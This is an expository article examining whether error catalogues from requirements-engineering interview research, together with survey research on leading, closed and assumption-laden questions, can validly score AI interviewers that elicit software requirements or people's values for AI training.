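# Interviewer errors in requirements engineering and their use in scoring AI interviewers that elicit preferences

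## Requirements interviews, AI interviewers and the argument for transfer

Requirements elicitation means finding out from people what a planned software system should do and what qualities it should have. It is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with deciding what to build. The people to ask are the system's stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in it, including the buyer, the staff who will use it, and others it will affect. Stakeholders often know what they want only in the most general terms, according to O'Reilly's *Requirements elicitation*, a section of a software engineering textbook. Zowghi and Coulin add in *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of the field's techniques, that requirements partly emerge and develop during the process, which is why the field speaks of eliciting them and not just collecting them.

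Interviews are the usual way to elicit requirements. Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering*, surveyed people from 228 organisations in ten countries and found that interviews, facilitated meetings such as workshops, and prototyping (showing people a rough version of the system) were each used at more than half of them. The three figures were too close to rank. Among people who build software with machine-learning components, interviews were the most common technique, named by about 56 per cent of the respondents in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), compared with 44 per cent for prototyping.

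In an interview, participants can ask what a question means and the analyst can follow up a surprising answer. A questionnaire reaches many people quickly but allows neither. Interviews can also uncover tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but cannot explain. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, point out that experts may become less aware of how they do a task as they grow more skilled at it, so an analyst who only asks for a description will miss a good deal. Interviews are hard to extend to large groups because someone with training has to plan, schedule, hold and analyse each one.

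### Before, during and after an interview

To prepare, the analyst mainly has to study the setting in which the system will run (including existing work processes and office politics), identify the stakeholders, and decide what the interview should find out. The analyst then chooses how closely to script the questions. In a structured interview, the analyst asks a fixed list of questions, which is rigorous but tends to shut out new ideas. An unstructured interview follows the conversation and may miss whole topics. A semi-structured interview combines a prepared list with questions that the analyst adapts to the answers.

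In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) drew rules for interview scripts from the literature. The script should serve the goal of the interview, open with an introduction and close with a summary. It should begin with questions that would fit almost any project, such as who will use the system, and proceed in an order the stakeholder can follow. The questions should be open, short, specific, free of jargon and asked one per turn.

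While listening to a stakeholder, the analyst also has to make sense of an unfamiliar trade, remember which topics remain, and decide whether to probe each answer or move on. A stakeholder who says that reports must arrive "quickly" may mean within seconds or by the end of the week, and only a follow-up question will settle it. Long replies make it harder to choose a follow-up because they may contain several points worth pursuing. Shen and colleagues warn against staying on one topic so long that others go unasked, and against switching topics so often that none is explored in depth.

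Afterwards the analyst writes up the findings and reconciles them, negotiating if stakeholders want incompatible things. The analyst also sets priorities and checks the requirements with the stakeholders and against the project's goals, which often leads to more interviews. The result is usually a set of requirements in ordinary language with some simple diagrams, and the source, priority and reason for each requirement. It is seldom complete, and Zowghi and Coulin observe that time and money often determine when elicitation ends.

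### AI interviewers and their two uses

An AI interviewer is a language model that chooses and asks the questions in a live interview. Other software assists a human interviewer, who still decides what to ask. For example, Singhal and colleagues built an assistant that transcribes a video call, ticks off the topics on the script and suggests three follow-up questions at the press of a button.

One use of AI interviewers is to find out what a client wants from a piece of software. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, built a chatbot for this on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The simpler of its two main versions has a three-sentence prompt telling it to ask the stakeholder about the business and the project, one question at a time, or two if they concern the same topic. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) presents another such system. An AI coding agent also needs to find out what the user wants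 when someone asks it for a program in a sentence or two and leaves out most of the details. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents in this situation by giving them a vague request and letting them question a simulated user, a program that answers from a hidden record of requirements. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, argue that as models get better at writing code, the bottleneck in automated software development shifts to learning what users want.

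Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop tells an AI interviewer that she wants a website where customers can book repairs. The interviewer asks what happens when the mechanic finds a second fault. She says that if the extra work will cost more than 40 euros, she calls the customer and waits for approval. The system must therefore be able to put a job on hold until the customer approves the extra cost, a requirement that her original request did not include.

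The other use is to find out what people want from AI models. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. Claude drafts an interview plan, which human researchers review and edit. Claude then interviews each participant by text for 10 to 15 minutes, and afterwards helps a researcher analyse the transcripts. The company first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals and then opened it to its users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries, held in a single week. Requirements engineers would call these interviews semi-structured, because everyone got the same core questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude adapted its follow-up questions to the replies.

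Such interviews become value elicitation for AI training when their purpose is to shape how an AI model behaves. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the conversations could help improve Claude's character and training process. On its *Societal Impacts* research team's page, the company says it turns findings into changes to Claude's behaviour. In its privacy notice for sessions from 23 March 2026 onwards, it reserves the right to use responses for "research and improvements". Anthropic states these purposes without specifying how much any one answer counts.

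For example, suppose an AI interviewer asks a retired teacher how an AI model should respond when a sixteen-year-old asks it to write his history essay. She says it should refuse. When the interviewer asks why, she explains that the boy would learn nothing, and on reflection she would like the model to help him find an argument but leave the writing to him. The developer pools her answer with thousands of others and uses them to adjust how the model handles such requests.

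### What it would take for a score to be valid

Researchers have published catalogues of the errors that people make when they interview stakeholders, and Korn and colleagues have applied one of them to their chatbot. An error score is a count or rating of the catalogue's errors in one interview. The score describes only that interview's transcript, so it takes separate evidence to show that an interviewer with three errors elicits better than one with nine. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the way users interpret a score. Assessing the validity of error scores involves three separate questions.

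Do raters agree? If two people read the same transcript and mark different questions as errors, the score depends on who did the marking. Simple percentages flatter the raters here, because most questions contain no error and two careless raters will agree on most of them anyway. Suppose each of two raters marks 10 questions out of 100 as leading (worded so as to favour one answer), and that only 4 of these are the same questions. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, which makes 88 per cent. But two raters who each marked 10 questions at random would agree on about 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

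κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Jin and colleagues used kappa to compare an automatic judge with human experts, and followed the convention that values above 0.60 show substantial agreement.

To test whether the error score predicts a good outcome, researchers have to measure the outcome separately from the errors. Suppose the shop owner has 20 requirements and the interview records 15, of which 12 are really hers. Its recall, the share of her requirements that were recorded, is 60 per cent, and its precision, the share of recorded requirements that are correct, is 80 per cent. If the score is predictive, interviews with lower error scores should do better on such measures. But nobody has a complete list of a real client's requirements. Jin and colleagues therefore use a simulated user, to which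 they assign a fixed set of hidden requirements, and count how many an interviewer draws out.

The list may not cover all the ways an interviewer can fail. For example, an AI interviewer might ask the shop owner twenty faultless questions and then include in its summary an online payment feature that she never mentioned. If the list contained only errors in questioning, this interview would get a perfect score. Raters could agree completely on that score even though it misses the error in the summary.

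A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, and an answer that holds for human interviewers may not hold for AI. With people, a short list of errors can measure overall skill better than its coverage suggests. A nervous beginner who asks leading questions probably also forgets topics and mishears answers, so the errors on the list are evidence of others that are not on it. Language models may not fail in the same combinations. A model could word every question well and still overlook half of what the client said.

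### The argument for transfer

Using the catalogues to score AI interviewers, whether they ask about software or values, requires an argument like the following.

1. The catalogues list behaviours that worsen what an interview elicits.
2. These behaviours do so whether a person or an AI asks the questions.
3. Raters can identify them reliably in transcripts.
4. The list covers the main ways in which an AI interviewer fails.
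5. A person whose values an interviewer elicits for AI training stands to the interviewer as a software stakeholder does.

Therefore an error score validly measures how well an AI elicits what people want.

Because a score adds up errors, the claim about harm (premise 1) must be that the total tracks the quality of the result, not only that each behaviour does some damage. A plain count favours an interviewer that asks two polite questions and stops, since such an interviewer will commit very few errors. A plain count also gives a clumsy greeting the same weight as a leading question.

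Premise 2, that the harm is the same when an AI asks, depends partly on how people treat a machine. They might defer to it more than to a human analyst, which would make a leading question more harmful, or they might contradict it more freely. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its first 1,250 interviews that the participants knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed what they said.

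Reliable identification (premise 3) may be easier with a text-based AI interviewer, because the transcript contains everything the interviewer and interviewee exchanged. The transcript of a spoken interview leaves out tone of voice and facial expression, which some judgements about an interviewer's manner depend on.

Coverage (premise 4) is less secure for AI interviewers than for most human ones, because a developer can write the catalogue into the model's instructions. Singhal and colleagues did much the same for their assistant. To prevent common interviewer errors, its prompt requires follow-up questions to be open, non-leading and under 20 words. This is a sensible way to build a tool. But if an AI interviewer has been given the catalogue as instructions, a good score on it mainly shows that the interviewer followed them, and the score doesn't measure errors the catalogue omits.

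The argument needs the comparison between the two kinds of interviewee (premise 5) only for value elicitation. The first four premises are enough for the bicycle shop, so the argument could hold for software and fail for the teacher. The other premises can also hold for one use and not the other, because the same error may do lasting damage in one and little in the other. If a leading question pushes the shop owner into asking for a feature she does not want, she may notice when the developer shows her a prototype, whereas the teacher may never see how the developer used her answer.

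## How the error catalogues were made and what they list

The error catalogues began as teaching aids. Computer science students get little practice in interviewing before they do it at work, and researchers who taught them thought a list of typical errors would help. *Common Mistakes of Student Analysts in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Donati, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017) presents the first concise list. The researchers gave 36 students an ordinary introduction to requirements interviews, recorded 18 interviews, and asked interview experts to analyse the recordings. The experts identified nine main communication errors, which the paper lists with examples and advice on correcting them.

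In each interview, a student analyst questioned another student, who played a customer and had thought up a new computer system for the role. The interviews were unstructured, and the analysts did not have to write anything up afterwards. The experts therefore judged only the conversation and had no record of what the analyst had understood.

In a larger study, *Learning from Mistakes*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2018) found 34 errors, 21 of which they counted as new. The new ones concern teamwork, organisation and the analyst's attitude. The other 13 correspond to the original nine, so some of the nine must have been split into more than one error.

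### Thirty-four errors in 28 interviews

The participants were 110 master's students of information technology at the University of Technology Sydney, who worked in 28 teams of three or four. Each team got a one-page brief for one of two projects and had 15 minutes to interview the customer, a business owner paying for the system. Muneera Bano, a requirements researcher and the course tutor, played the customer in every interview so that the teams would hear consistent answers. Each team held three interviews, but the catalogue is based only on each team's first.

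By then the students had attended lectures and a practice workshop. Their teachers had also assigned them an online course, made videos of good and bad interviews for them, and shown them the list by Donati and colleagues. If this preparation eliminated an error, the new catalogue would not include it.

The researchers had four written accounts of the interviews. After each interview, Bano described her impressions as the customer. An observer who had sat in the room wrote them down (1,635 words in all) and added separate notes (4,451 words). The researchers included Bano's impressions to catch problems an outsider might miss, such as a failure of rapport. Two reviewers, a lecturer from another university and a business analyst, later listened to the seven hours of recordings and independently wrote down the errors they heard (4,748 and 3,546 words).

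The researchers turned these 14,380 words into a list using thematic coding, a method of sorting free text into categories. Two of them arranged the notes by team, labelled each error mentioned, and counted how many teams had made it. They then grouped the errors into seven themes. A third researcher checked the result, and they settled disagreements about names and groupings by discussion. They did not report kappa or any other measure of agreement, and other researchers might well have divided the same notes into 25 errors or 50.

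The most common errors were these:

| Error | Teams (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Asking vague questions | 21 |
| Ending without a summary | 19 |
| Not building rapport with the customer | 16 |
| Opening wrongly or asking questions in the wrong order | 15 |
| Not finding out who the other stakeholders are | 12 |

The figures count teams, so a team that asked one vague question and a team that asked ten each add one to the 21. The figures also don't measure harm. Bano and colleagues looked at the teams' minutes only after finishing the list, to see whether errors went with poor understanding. They found that badly formulated and omitted questions did, but did not claim that these errors caused the poor understanding. An expert's opinion that a behaviour was poor was therefore enough to put it in the catalogue, without evidence that it had made the team miss a requirement.

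### What the questionnaire contains

Bano, Zowghi and colleagues extended the study in *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2019), turning the list into a questionnaire for rating a later cohort's interviews. The rater listens to a whole interview and then marks agreement with 33 statements, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Since the statements describe errors, a high score means a good interview. The statements are listed below, and their subject is "the analyst" unless another is given.

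| Category | Statements |
|---|---|
| Question formulation | asked vague questions; asked technical questions; asked questions that appeared irrelevant to me; asked the customer for solutions; asked long and overly complex questions; formulated their questions in a way that appeared incorrect to me |
| Question omission | did not ask for additional stakeholders; did not ask probing questions to confirm their understanding; did not ask about the existing system or business process; did not ask questions about feature prioritisation; did not ask information about the problem domain; did not identify goals and success criteria; did not ask all the questions that I consider relevant |
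| Order of interview | did not perform a summary at the end of the interview; started the interview by asking direct questions about the system; asked questions in an order that appeared incorrect to me; repeated the same questions multiple times |
| Communication skills | the dialogue style appears unnatural to me; showed poor communication skills; showed poor listening skills; spoke with a low and unclear tone |
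| Analyst behaviour | showed lack of confidence; appeared overconfident or arrogant; showed a passive attitude; showed a behaviour that appeared unprofessional to me |
| Customer interaction | did not create rapport with the customer; tried to influence the customer; interrupted the customer |
| Teamwork and planning | there was lack of coordination and choreography among team members; did not manage their time in a proper way; showed a lack of preparation on the domain; looked like they did not plan the interview; there were long pauses |

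**Question formulation.** The researchers called a question vague if it could mean several things or if they could find no reasonable meaning in it. Their examples include "What are your expectations?" and "What is the impact of the project to your business?" Both are open questions, and the reviewers objected partly because the students asked them out of context. A question was technical if the person lacked the technical knowledge to answer it. One team asked the business owner about the "minimum viable product", developers' jargon for the smallest version worth releasing, and she had to ask what they meant. The same question might have suited the technical expert whom students could meet in a later interview. A reviewer cited a question about customers' access to the inventory as an example of an incorrect question. The team had asked it after the owner explained who dealt with the inventory.

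**Question omission.** To notice a missing question, a rater needs a view of what the analyst should have asked. The standard here was a first interview with a project's sponsor, from which the team should learn whom to interview next. One team gathered plenty of details but did not ask about the problem or the existing process, and the reviewer thought the team lacked the bigger picture.

**Order of interview.** In the sequence the course taught, the analyst builds rapport, learns how the business works now, asks what goes wrong, moves on to the new system, and ends by summarising the findings for the customer to confirm. The statements in this category mostly describe departures from that sequence. One team opened by asking for the project's success criteria, before asking what the customer wanted.

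**Communication skills.** Reviewers described analysts who read from a sheet of paper, did not listen, and asked the same question twice. One reviewer thought a team followed textbook practice too visibly and found its interview "scholastic" and unconvincing in places. The reviewer suspected that leaving the script now and then would have drawn out more details of the project.

**Analyst behaviour.** This category had few observations. The questionnaire treats both too little and too much confidence as errors. One student who had worked as a business analyst relied on experience instead of planning with the team, and Bano and colleagues attribute the team's additional errors to that student's overconfidence and intimidating manner.

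**Customer interaction.** Sixteen teams went straight to their questions without building rapport. When other teams tried, their small talk often sounded copied from the online course. Reviewers also noted that some analysts interrupted the customer and some kept promoting their own ideas when the customer disagreed.

The teamwork and planning category covers team members talking over one another, arriving late, leaving long pauses or finishing before their 15 minutes were up. Much of this category exists because the students conducted their interviews in groups.

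Six of the 33 statements explicitly refer to the rater's own view, with phrases such as "appeared incorrect to me", and others depend on it just as much. For example, two raters can agree about everything an analyst said but disagree about whether the analyst seemed arrogant.

### Criteria collected from the literature

To make their catalogue, Shen and colleagues searched by keyword for papers in requirements engineering, software engineering and human-computer interaction that described what a good interview question should do or avoid. They extracted 28 criteria from 14 papers. If a paper contained only a recommendation, they listed its opposite as an error. For example, the advice that a question should elicit one kind of requirement at a time became the error of asking about several kinds at once. Some of the listed errors may therefore never have been observed in an interview.

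They kept the 14 criteria on follow-up questions and question framing, and used them to guide and test a language model that suggests questions. They chose these two groups because most interview questions depend on what the stakeholder has just said, and all of them need to be worded well.

Five criteria describe failures to follow up:

- not bringing out assumptions that the stakeholder makes without justifying them
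- not considering alternatives
- letting an unclear statement pass
- letting a contradictory statement pass
- not drawing out tacit knowledge

The other nine describe badly framed questions:

- a generic question, unrelated to the domain
- a question that is too long or complicated
- a question that contains jargon
- a question that takes technical knowledge to answer
- a question unsuited to the interviewee's profile
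- a request for a solution
- a question about several kinds of requirement at once
- a vague question with more than one interpretation
- a vague question with no reasonable meaning

A rater can apply these criteria to one exchange at a time, looking at what the stakeholder said and what the interviewer asked next, whereas the 2019 questionnaire calls for a single judgement on the whole interview. The criteria also divide some errors more finely. The last two split the definition of vagueness that Bano and colleagues had used for a single error. Similarly, suppose an AI interviewer asks the owner of the bicycle repair shop whether her booking site should use a relational database. This is one error on the questionnaire, asking a technical question, but three under the criteria of Shen and colleagues, because the question requires technical knowledge, contains jargon and does not suit her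 profile. An error score that adds up entries will therefore depend on how the list divides errors, even if both raters object to exactly the same thing.

The rules for interview scripts that Singhal and colleagues collected recommend opening with questions that would fit almost any project. This conflicts with the criterion against generic questions unless the criterion applies only to follow-up questions, as Shen and colleagues used it. Someone who scored a full interview with it could penalise an AI interviewer for a sensible opening.

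### The missing items: leading and closed questions

The 2019 questionnaire has no statement about leading questions or closed questions (those that limit the reply to yes, no or a listed option). The 14 criteria of Shen and colleagues do not name either kind, although nine of them are about framing, where such errors would belong.

The original list of 34 errors is unlikely to have had an entry for them that was left out of the questionnaire. The questionnaire is only one statement short, and the missing error is probably "looking at the laptop". *SAPEER and REVERSESAPEER* (Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, 2020) mentions it as one of the 34, but the questionnaire has no matching statement, which makes sense because its raters had only sound recordings.

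The students did ask such questions. One team asked the business owner, "Do you want some specific features on the website?" This is a yes/no question in form, but Bano and colleagues classed it as vague. Another team asked why she thought an internet-based service system could be useful for the project, which presupposes that she did think so. Bano and colleagues classed this question as technical, took her reply as a sign that she had not understood, and concluded that the question had elicited nothing useful. According to the team's minutes, she said that the existing call system made it hard to track service staff and that an online one would help with tracking and availability. That seems a sensible answer, but it is doubtful that she would have brought up an online system if the analyst had simply asked what was wrong with the existing one.

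The statement closest to leading questions is "tried to influence the customer". The analysts who pushed their own ideas against the customer's objections clearly fit it. A rater could also apply it to a question with slanted wording, but doesn't have to, and raters have interpreted it in other ways. In *GPT-Powered Elicitation Interview Script Generator for Requirements Engineering Training* (2024), an expert checked interview scripts written by a language model against a list of common errors and found "influencing stakeholder" in most of them. In the notable instance, the features under discussion seemed fixed before the interview started, when they should have emerged from the conversation. This is a fault in the interview's plan and can occur without any leading questions.

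Two other statements might catch some cases. A rater who dislikes leading questions can mark the analyst down for formulating questions in a way that "appeared incorrect to me". A long run of closed questions may also make the dialogue seem unnatural, since the researchers listed interviews that resembled interrogations as a problem with communication skills. But both statements are so broad that the score would not show what the rater objected to.

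Suppose the AI interviewer asks the shop owner, "You'll want customers to pay online when they book, won't you?" The question is short, clear, relevant and free of technical terms, and it doesn't ask her for a solution. Of the six statements on question formulation, only the catch-all about incorrect wording could apply. An interviewer that asked twenty leading questions like this could still score well on question formulation.

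Shen and colleagues mention yes/no questions elsewhere in their paper. They sorted the follow-up questions from 14 interviews of their own into seven types by apparent purpose. One type was "preference-seeking", in which the interviewer expects a yes or no that confirms or rejects a provisional preference. They list it alongside types such as clarification and change of topic and do not suggest that it is an error. That is defensible, because a yes/no question is a quick way to check something the stakeholder has already said. But a score based on their criteria will not measure how much of an interview consisted of such questions.

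Recent work has the same gap. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) uses nine items for judging interviews, worded closely after the 2019 questionnaire. Six are about question formulation, one is about missing questions and two are about order. The item about influencing the customer is missing, so a rater can record a leading question only as "incorrect framing".

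Requirements engineers know that leading and closed questions can be a problem, and Singhal and colleagues told their interview assistant to avoid writing either. But the questionnaire that later researchers borrowed to count bad questions doesn't include these two kinds.

### Lists made by experts for novices

Bano and colleagues included an error in their catalogue if students made it and one of the experts remarked on it. This procedure favours conspicuous errors. Everyone notices when a customer has to ask what a question means, but an observer has less reason to write anything down when a customer goes along with a suggestion, because the conversation runs smoothly. The experts had also read the list by Donati and colleagues. Bano and colleagues asked them to set it aside, but concede that it may have influenced what the experts looked for.

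The setting also affected the entries. Most of the students were not native speakers of English, and reviewers attributed some of the confusion to weak language skills. Bano and colleagues answer, correctly, that someone can ask the right question in poor English, but they accept that native speakers might have produced different results. A teacher played the customer, and the students might have behaved differently with real customers. The interviews were first meetings with a sponsor, so the questionnaire may miss errors specific to later stages or to other kinds of stakeholder, as the researchers point out.

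A language model is unlikely to struggle with English or giggle from embarrassment, as the novices did. The catalogue's error frequencies are therefore a poor guide to which errors an AI interviewer will make, even where the error descriptions still apply.

The purpose throughout was to teach. Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, in *Learning Requirements Elicitation Interviews with Role-playing, Self-assessment and Peer-review* (2019), built a course around the catalogue. Students hold an interview, attend a lecture on the errors, rate their own recording and a classmate's, and then interview again. The researchers used 32 of the 34 errors, leaving out the laptop and team coordination because each student now interviewed alone over Skype. They also reversed the scale, so that 5 means strong agreement that the error occurred, and combined the ratings into a single number:

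M = (1/32) × Σ ½(self-rating + peer rating), summed over the 32 errors

M runs from 1 to 5, and a higher value means more errors. Every entry has equal weight. Suppose both raters answer 2 to every statement, so M is 2.00. If they change their answers on vague questions to 5, the highest rating, M rises only to 2.09. It would rise by the same amount if they instead changed their answers on speaking in a low and unclear tone to 5.

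To check the students' ratings, a tutor rated 20 of the interviews with the same questionnaire. The rank correlation between the tutor's scores and the students' averages was 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ferrari and colleagues call this a medium correlation and accept the students' ratings as an approximation of the tutor's. The approximation is loose, since the two sets of ranks share only about a tenth of their variance.

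For a course, a loose measure may be good enough. A student who listens to a recording and realises that she never summarised has learned something, whatever her total. Students who took the full course made fewer errors in their second interview, but so did a control group that had only practised, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The course had a clear advantage for only a few errors, namely asking the customer for solutions and leaving out the final summary. Ferrari and colleagues explain that simple advice can correct these, while faults of manner and communication take more experience to correct. The same may hold for a language model that has the catalogue in its instructions.

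Ferrari and colleagues also considered whether a catalogue drawn from group interviews might lack errors typical of one-to-one interviews, the format that AI interviewers normally use. They asked the students to name errors missing from the list, and every suggestion was traceable to an existing entry. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because only 22 students returned the feedback form and all of them had just attended a 37-minute lecture on which errors to look for.

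## Leading questions, closed questions and assumed knowledge

Psychologists and survey researchers studied leading and closed questions long before requirements engineers began to catalogue interviewer errors. They put different versions of a question to comparable groups and compared the answers, a method the makers of the catalogues did not use. Such an experiment can show that a wording changes people's answers, which an expert's disapproval of the wording cannot show. Survey researchers also studied assumed knowledge, the error of asking as if the person knew facts, terms or techniques they may not know. They asked people for opinions on laws that did not exist.

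### Telling the errors apart

A leading question is one whose wording or presuppositions favour one answer. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, define it similarly, as a question that "by its form or content" suggests the desired answer to a witness or leads the witness to it. Neither definition requires the interviewer to intend the suggestion. A closed question limits the reply to yes, no or a listed option. Many leading questions are also closed, but the owner of the bicycle repair shop could meet either kind without the other:

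| | Leading | Not leading |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | You'll want customers to pay online, won't you? | Do customers pay when they book or when they collect the bicycle? |
| Open | How much time would online booking save you? | What happens when a customer comes to collect a bicycle? |

The question about saving time lets her answer as she likes, but it takes for granted that online booking would save some.

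Whether a question is closed depends on which replies the interviewee thinks it allows, and grammar is an unreliable guide to this. "Could you describe a normal day in the shop?" has the form of a yes/no question, but hardly anyone would answer it with just "yes".

Closed questions are also easy to confuse with specific ones. A question is specific if its topic is narrow, regardless of how freely the person can answer. "What do you do with a bicycle that nobody collects?" is specific, but it is still an open question. "Is business going well?" is closed even though its topic is broad. An interviewer can therefore follow the usual advice to ask short, specific questions without asking any closed ones.

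Assumed knowledge overlaps with jargon, but rewording a question removes only the jargon. An AI interviewer that asks the shop owner about her "peak concurrent load" could instead ask how many customers try to book at the same moment on her busiest day. She would understand that question but might still not know the answer. The interviewer can ask her about a "bottom bracket", which is jargon to most people, because she has replaced hundreds of them.

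One of the student teams that Bano and colleagues studied made this error in ordinary words. The team asked the business owner how many customers and services there were per week. She said it varied and a senior employee could give exact figures. The researchers classed the question as irrelevant to a first interview and saw no relevant information in the reply. That seems harsh, since she had told the team whom to ask next, which many other teams never found out.

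Raters have trouble judging whether a question assumes too much knowledge, because that depends on the interviewee as well as the question. Shen and colleagues had a human analyst and GPT-4o check the same 30 interview questions against their criteria. The analyst found jargon in seven questions, a need for technical knowledge in five, and a mismatch with the interviewee's profile in five. GPT-4o found these problems in one, one and none. The two agreed on the mismatch criterion for 25 of the 30 questions (83 per cent), but GPT-4o had passed every question, so kappa was 0. GPT-4o saw only the interviewee's last remark and the question that followed, which is rarely enough to tell what someone knows.

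### How leading questions change answers

In Loftus and Palmer's first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film they wrote an account of the accident and answered a questionnaire. Nine of the students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Each of the other four groups of nine read it with a different verb in place of "hit". The average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted", through 34.0 for "hit", to 40.8 for "smashed".

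The students were poor judges of speed. Four of the films showed crashes staged at known speeds. The average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40. Doubling the real speed barely changed the estimates, but changing one verb in the question shifted them by up to nine miles per hour. People who have little other information may rely on the wording of the question.

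Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. The verb might have affected only the answer, by swaying students who were wavering between 30 and 40, or it might have altered students' memory of the accident. To test these explanations, they showed 150 students a film of another accident. They asked 50 students the speed question with "smashed", 50 the same question with "hit", and 50 no speed question. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film had shown none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group without a speed question.

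The "smashed" group had also estimated higher speeds (10.5 miles per hour against 8.0), which explains only part of the difference, since faster crashes break more glass. Among students who had given similar estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely to report glass, compared with 18 points overall. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the word had merged with what the students remembered seeing.

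If a leading question only sways the person's answer, a neutral question later can correct it. If the leading question changes what she remembers, or helps her form a preference she did not have before, asking again will produce the same altered answer.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of the verb. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, ran three online experiments in which 1,204 people watched a short clip of a two-car accident. Speed estimates did not differ significantly between "smashed" and "hit", or between "smashed" and "contacted", a pair chosen for the starkest contrast. They cite several earlier failures, going back to 1978. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only one replication in its entry *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, which used a sports collision and also failed.

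Holmes and colleagues found that people who wrote longer descriptions of the accident before the speed question were less affected by the verb. Its effect was smaller by a little over one mile per hour for every ten extra words. This is thin evidence that an interviewer should let people tell their own story first. In the first two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people either to describe the accident or to list countries and their capitals, and the description made no difference on average. The people who wrote more may simply have been watching more closely.

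In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes preparations for a larger replication in about 20 languages. Elizabeth Loftus told him that the original students may have heard glass breaking in the film, although they saw none. If so, their reports of broken glass had some basis. But all three groups saw the same film, so the sound alone cannot explain why one group reported glass more than twice as often as the others.

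Supplying a false detail affects answers more reliably than choosing a loaded verb. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) showed people a car accident created in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Participants later read statements, supposedly from other witnesses, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. Those who read about the wrong sign were less likely to report the right one. Because some of them might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, participants in a second study bet points on their answers according to their confidence. The effect was smaller in that study but still present.

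These were statements, but questions can introduce details in the same way. Holmes and colleagues mention another of Loftus's questions, about how fast a white car was going "when it ran the stop sign". Anyone who answers with a speed has accepted that there was a stop sign. An interviewer would do the same to the shop owner by asking "How long before the appointment should the reminder go out?" when she has never mentioned reminders. If she says a day, the transcript will contain a precisely specified reminder feature, which a reader could easily mistake for something she asked for.

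A question can favour one answer even without loaded words or false details. One cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and asked another group whether they agreed with the opposite. Close to 60 per cent agreed in each group. The usual remedy is a balanced question, which states both positions and asks the person to choose.

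The effect of balancing has replicated better than the effect of the verb. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, gave some people an agree/disagree statement about women in politics and others a balanced choice. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the form of the question affected the answers, and that the result was generally the same when the survey repeated the experiment in 1982.

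People differ in how prone they are to acquiescence, so researchers can't simply subtract it. *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser, 1977) reports that the choice between agree/disagree statements and balanced questions can change how strongly opinions appear to be related to education. If an AI interviewer keeps asking thousands of people "So would you agree that...?", an apparent difference in values between two groups could partly reflect how readily each group says yes.

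### What closed questions add and remove

Schuman and Presser also compared open and closed questions by asking what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of options, 61.5 per cent of people chose it, but only 4.6 per cent of people gave an answer of that kind when they had to use their own words.

It isn't obvious which figure is closer to what people believed. A list reminds people of things they value but would not have thought of in time, and it shows them what sort of answer the researcher has in mind. Without a list, one parent might say "reading", and another might consider independent thought too obvious to mention. But a list also excludes answers. The General Social Survey's version of the question has five options: thinking for oneself, working hard, helping others, obedience and popularity. A parent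 who would have said "honesty" has to pick something else.

Demo Memo's *What's the Most Important Thing Children Should Learn?* (2021) reports that the share of people choosing thinking for oneself in the closed version fell from 51.2 per cent in 1986 to 41.6 per cent in 2018, while the share choosing hard work rose from 11.2 to 27.6 per cent. A closed question is well suited to tracking change like this because everyone chooses from the same list. But these figures come only from the closed version, so they do not show whether people today would still answer an open version so differently.

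Closed questions have other advantages. According to *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* (2014), reading out a list of reasons encourages people to consider the issue from more sides, and may produce more reasons and fewer "don't know" replies. It may also make embarrassing answers easier to give, because people can take an option's presence on the list as tacit approval and do not have to put the answer into words themselves.

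In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) found little sign in American political surveys that open questions measure how articulate people are more than what they think, as some researchers have worried. Almost everyone answered, and the few who did not seemed uninterested in the particular topic rather than unable to answer open questions in general. In a later experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found that people's open comments on balance reflected the concerns that mattered to them.

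Effortmark's *Book review* quotes Schuman and Presser as saying that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", and that the phrasing of an open question can restrict answers in unintended ways. For example, if the AI interviewer asks the shop owner what her website should do, she will talk about the website, even if her real problem is that nobody answers the telephone. But Rosenfeld Media quotes a passage in which Schuman and Presser say that doing without open questions altogether would be a serious mistake. They recommended comparing both forms while developing a new question about values or problems.

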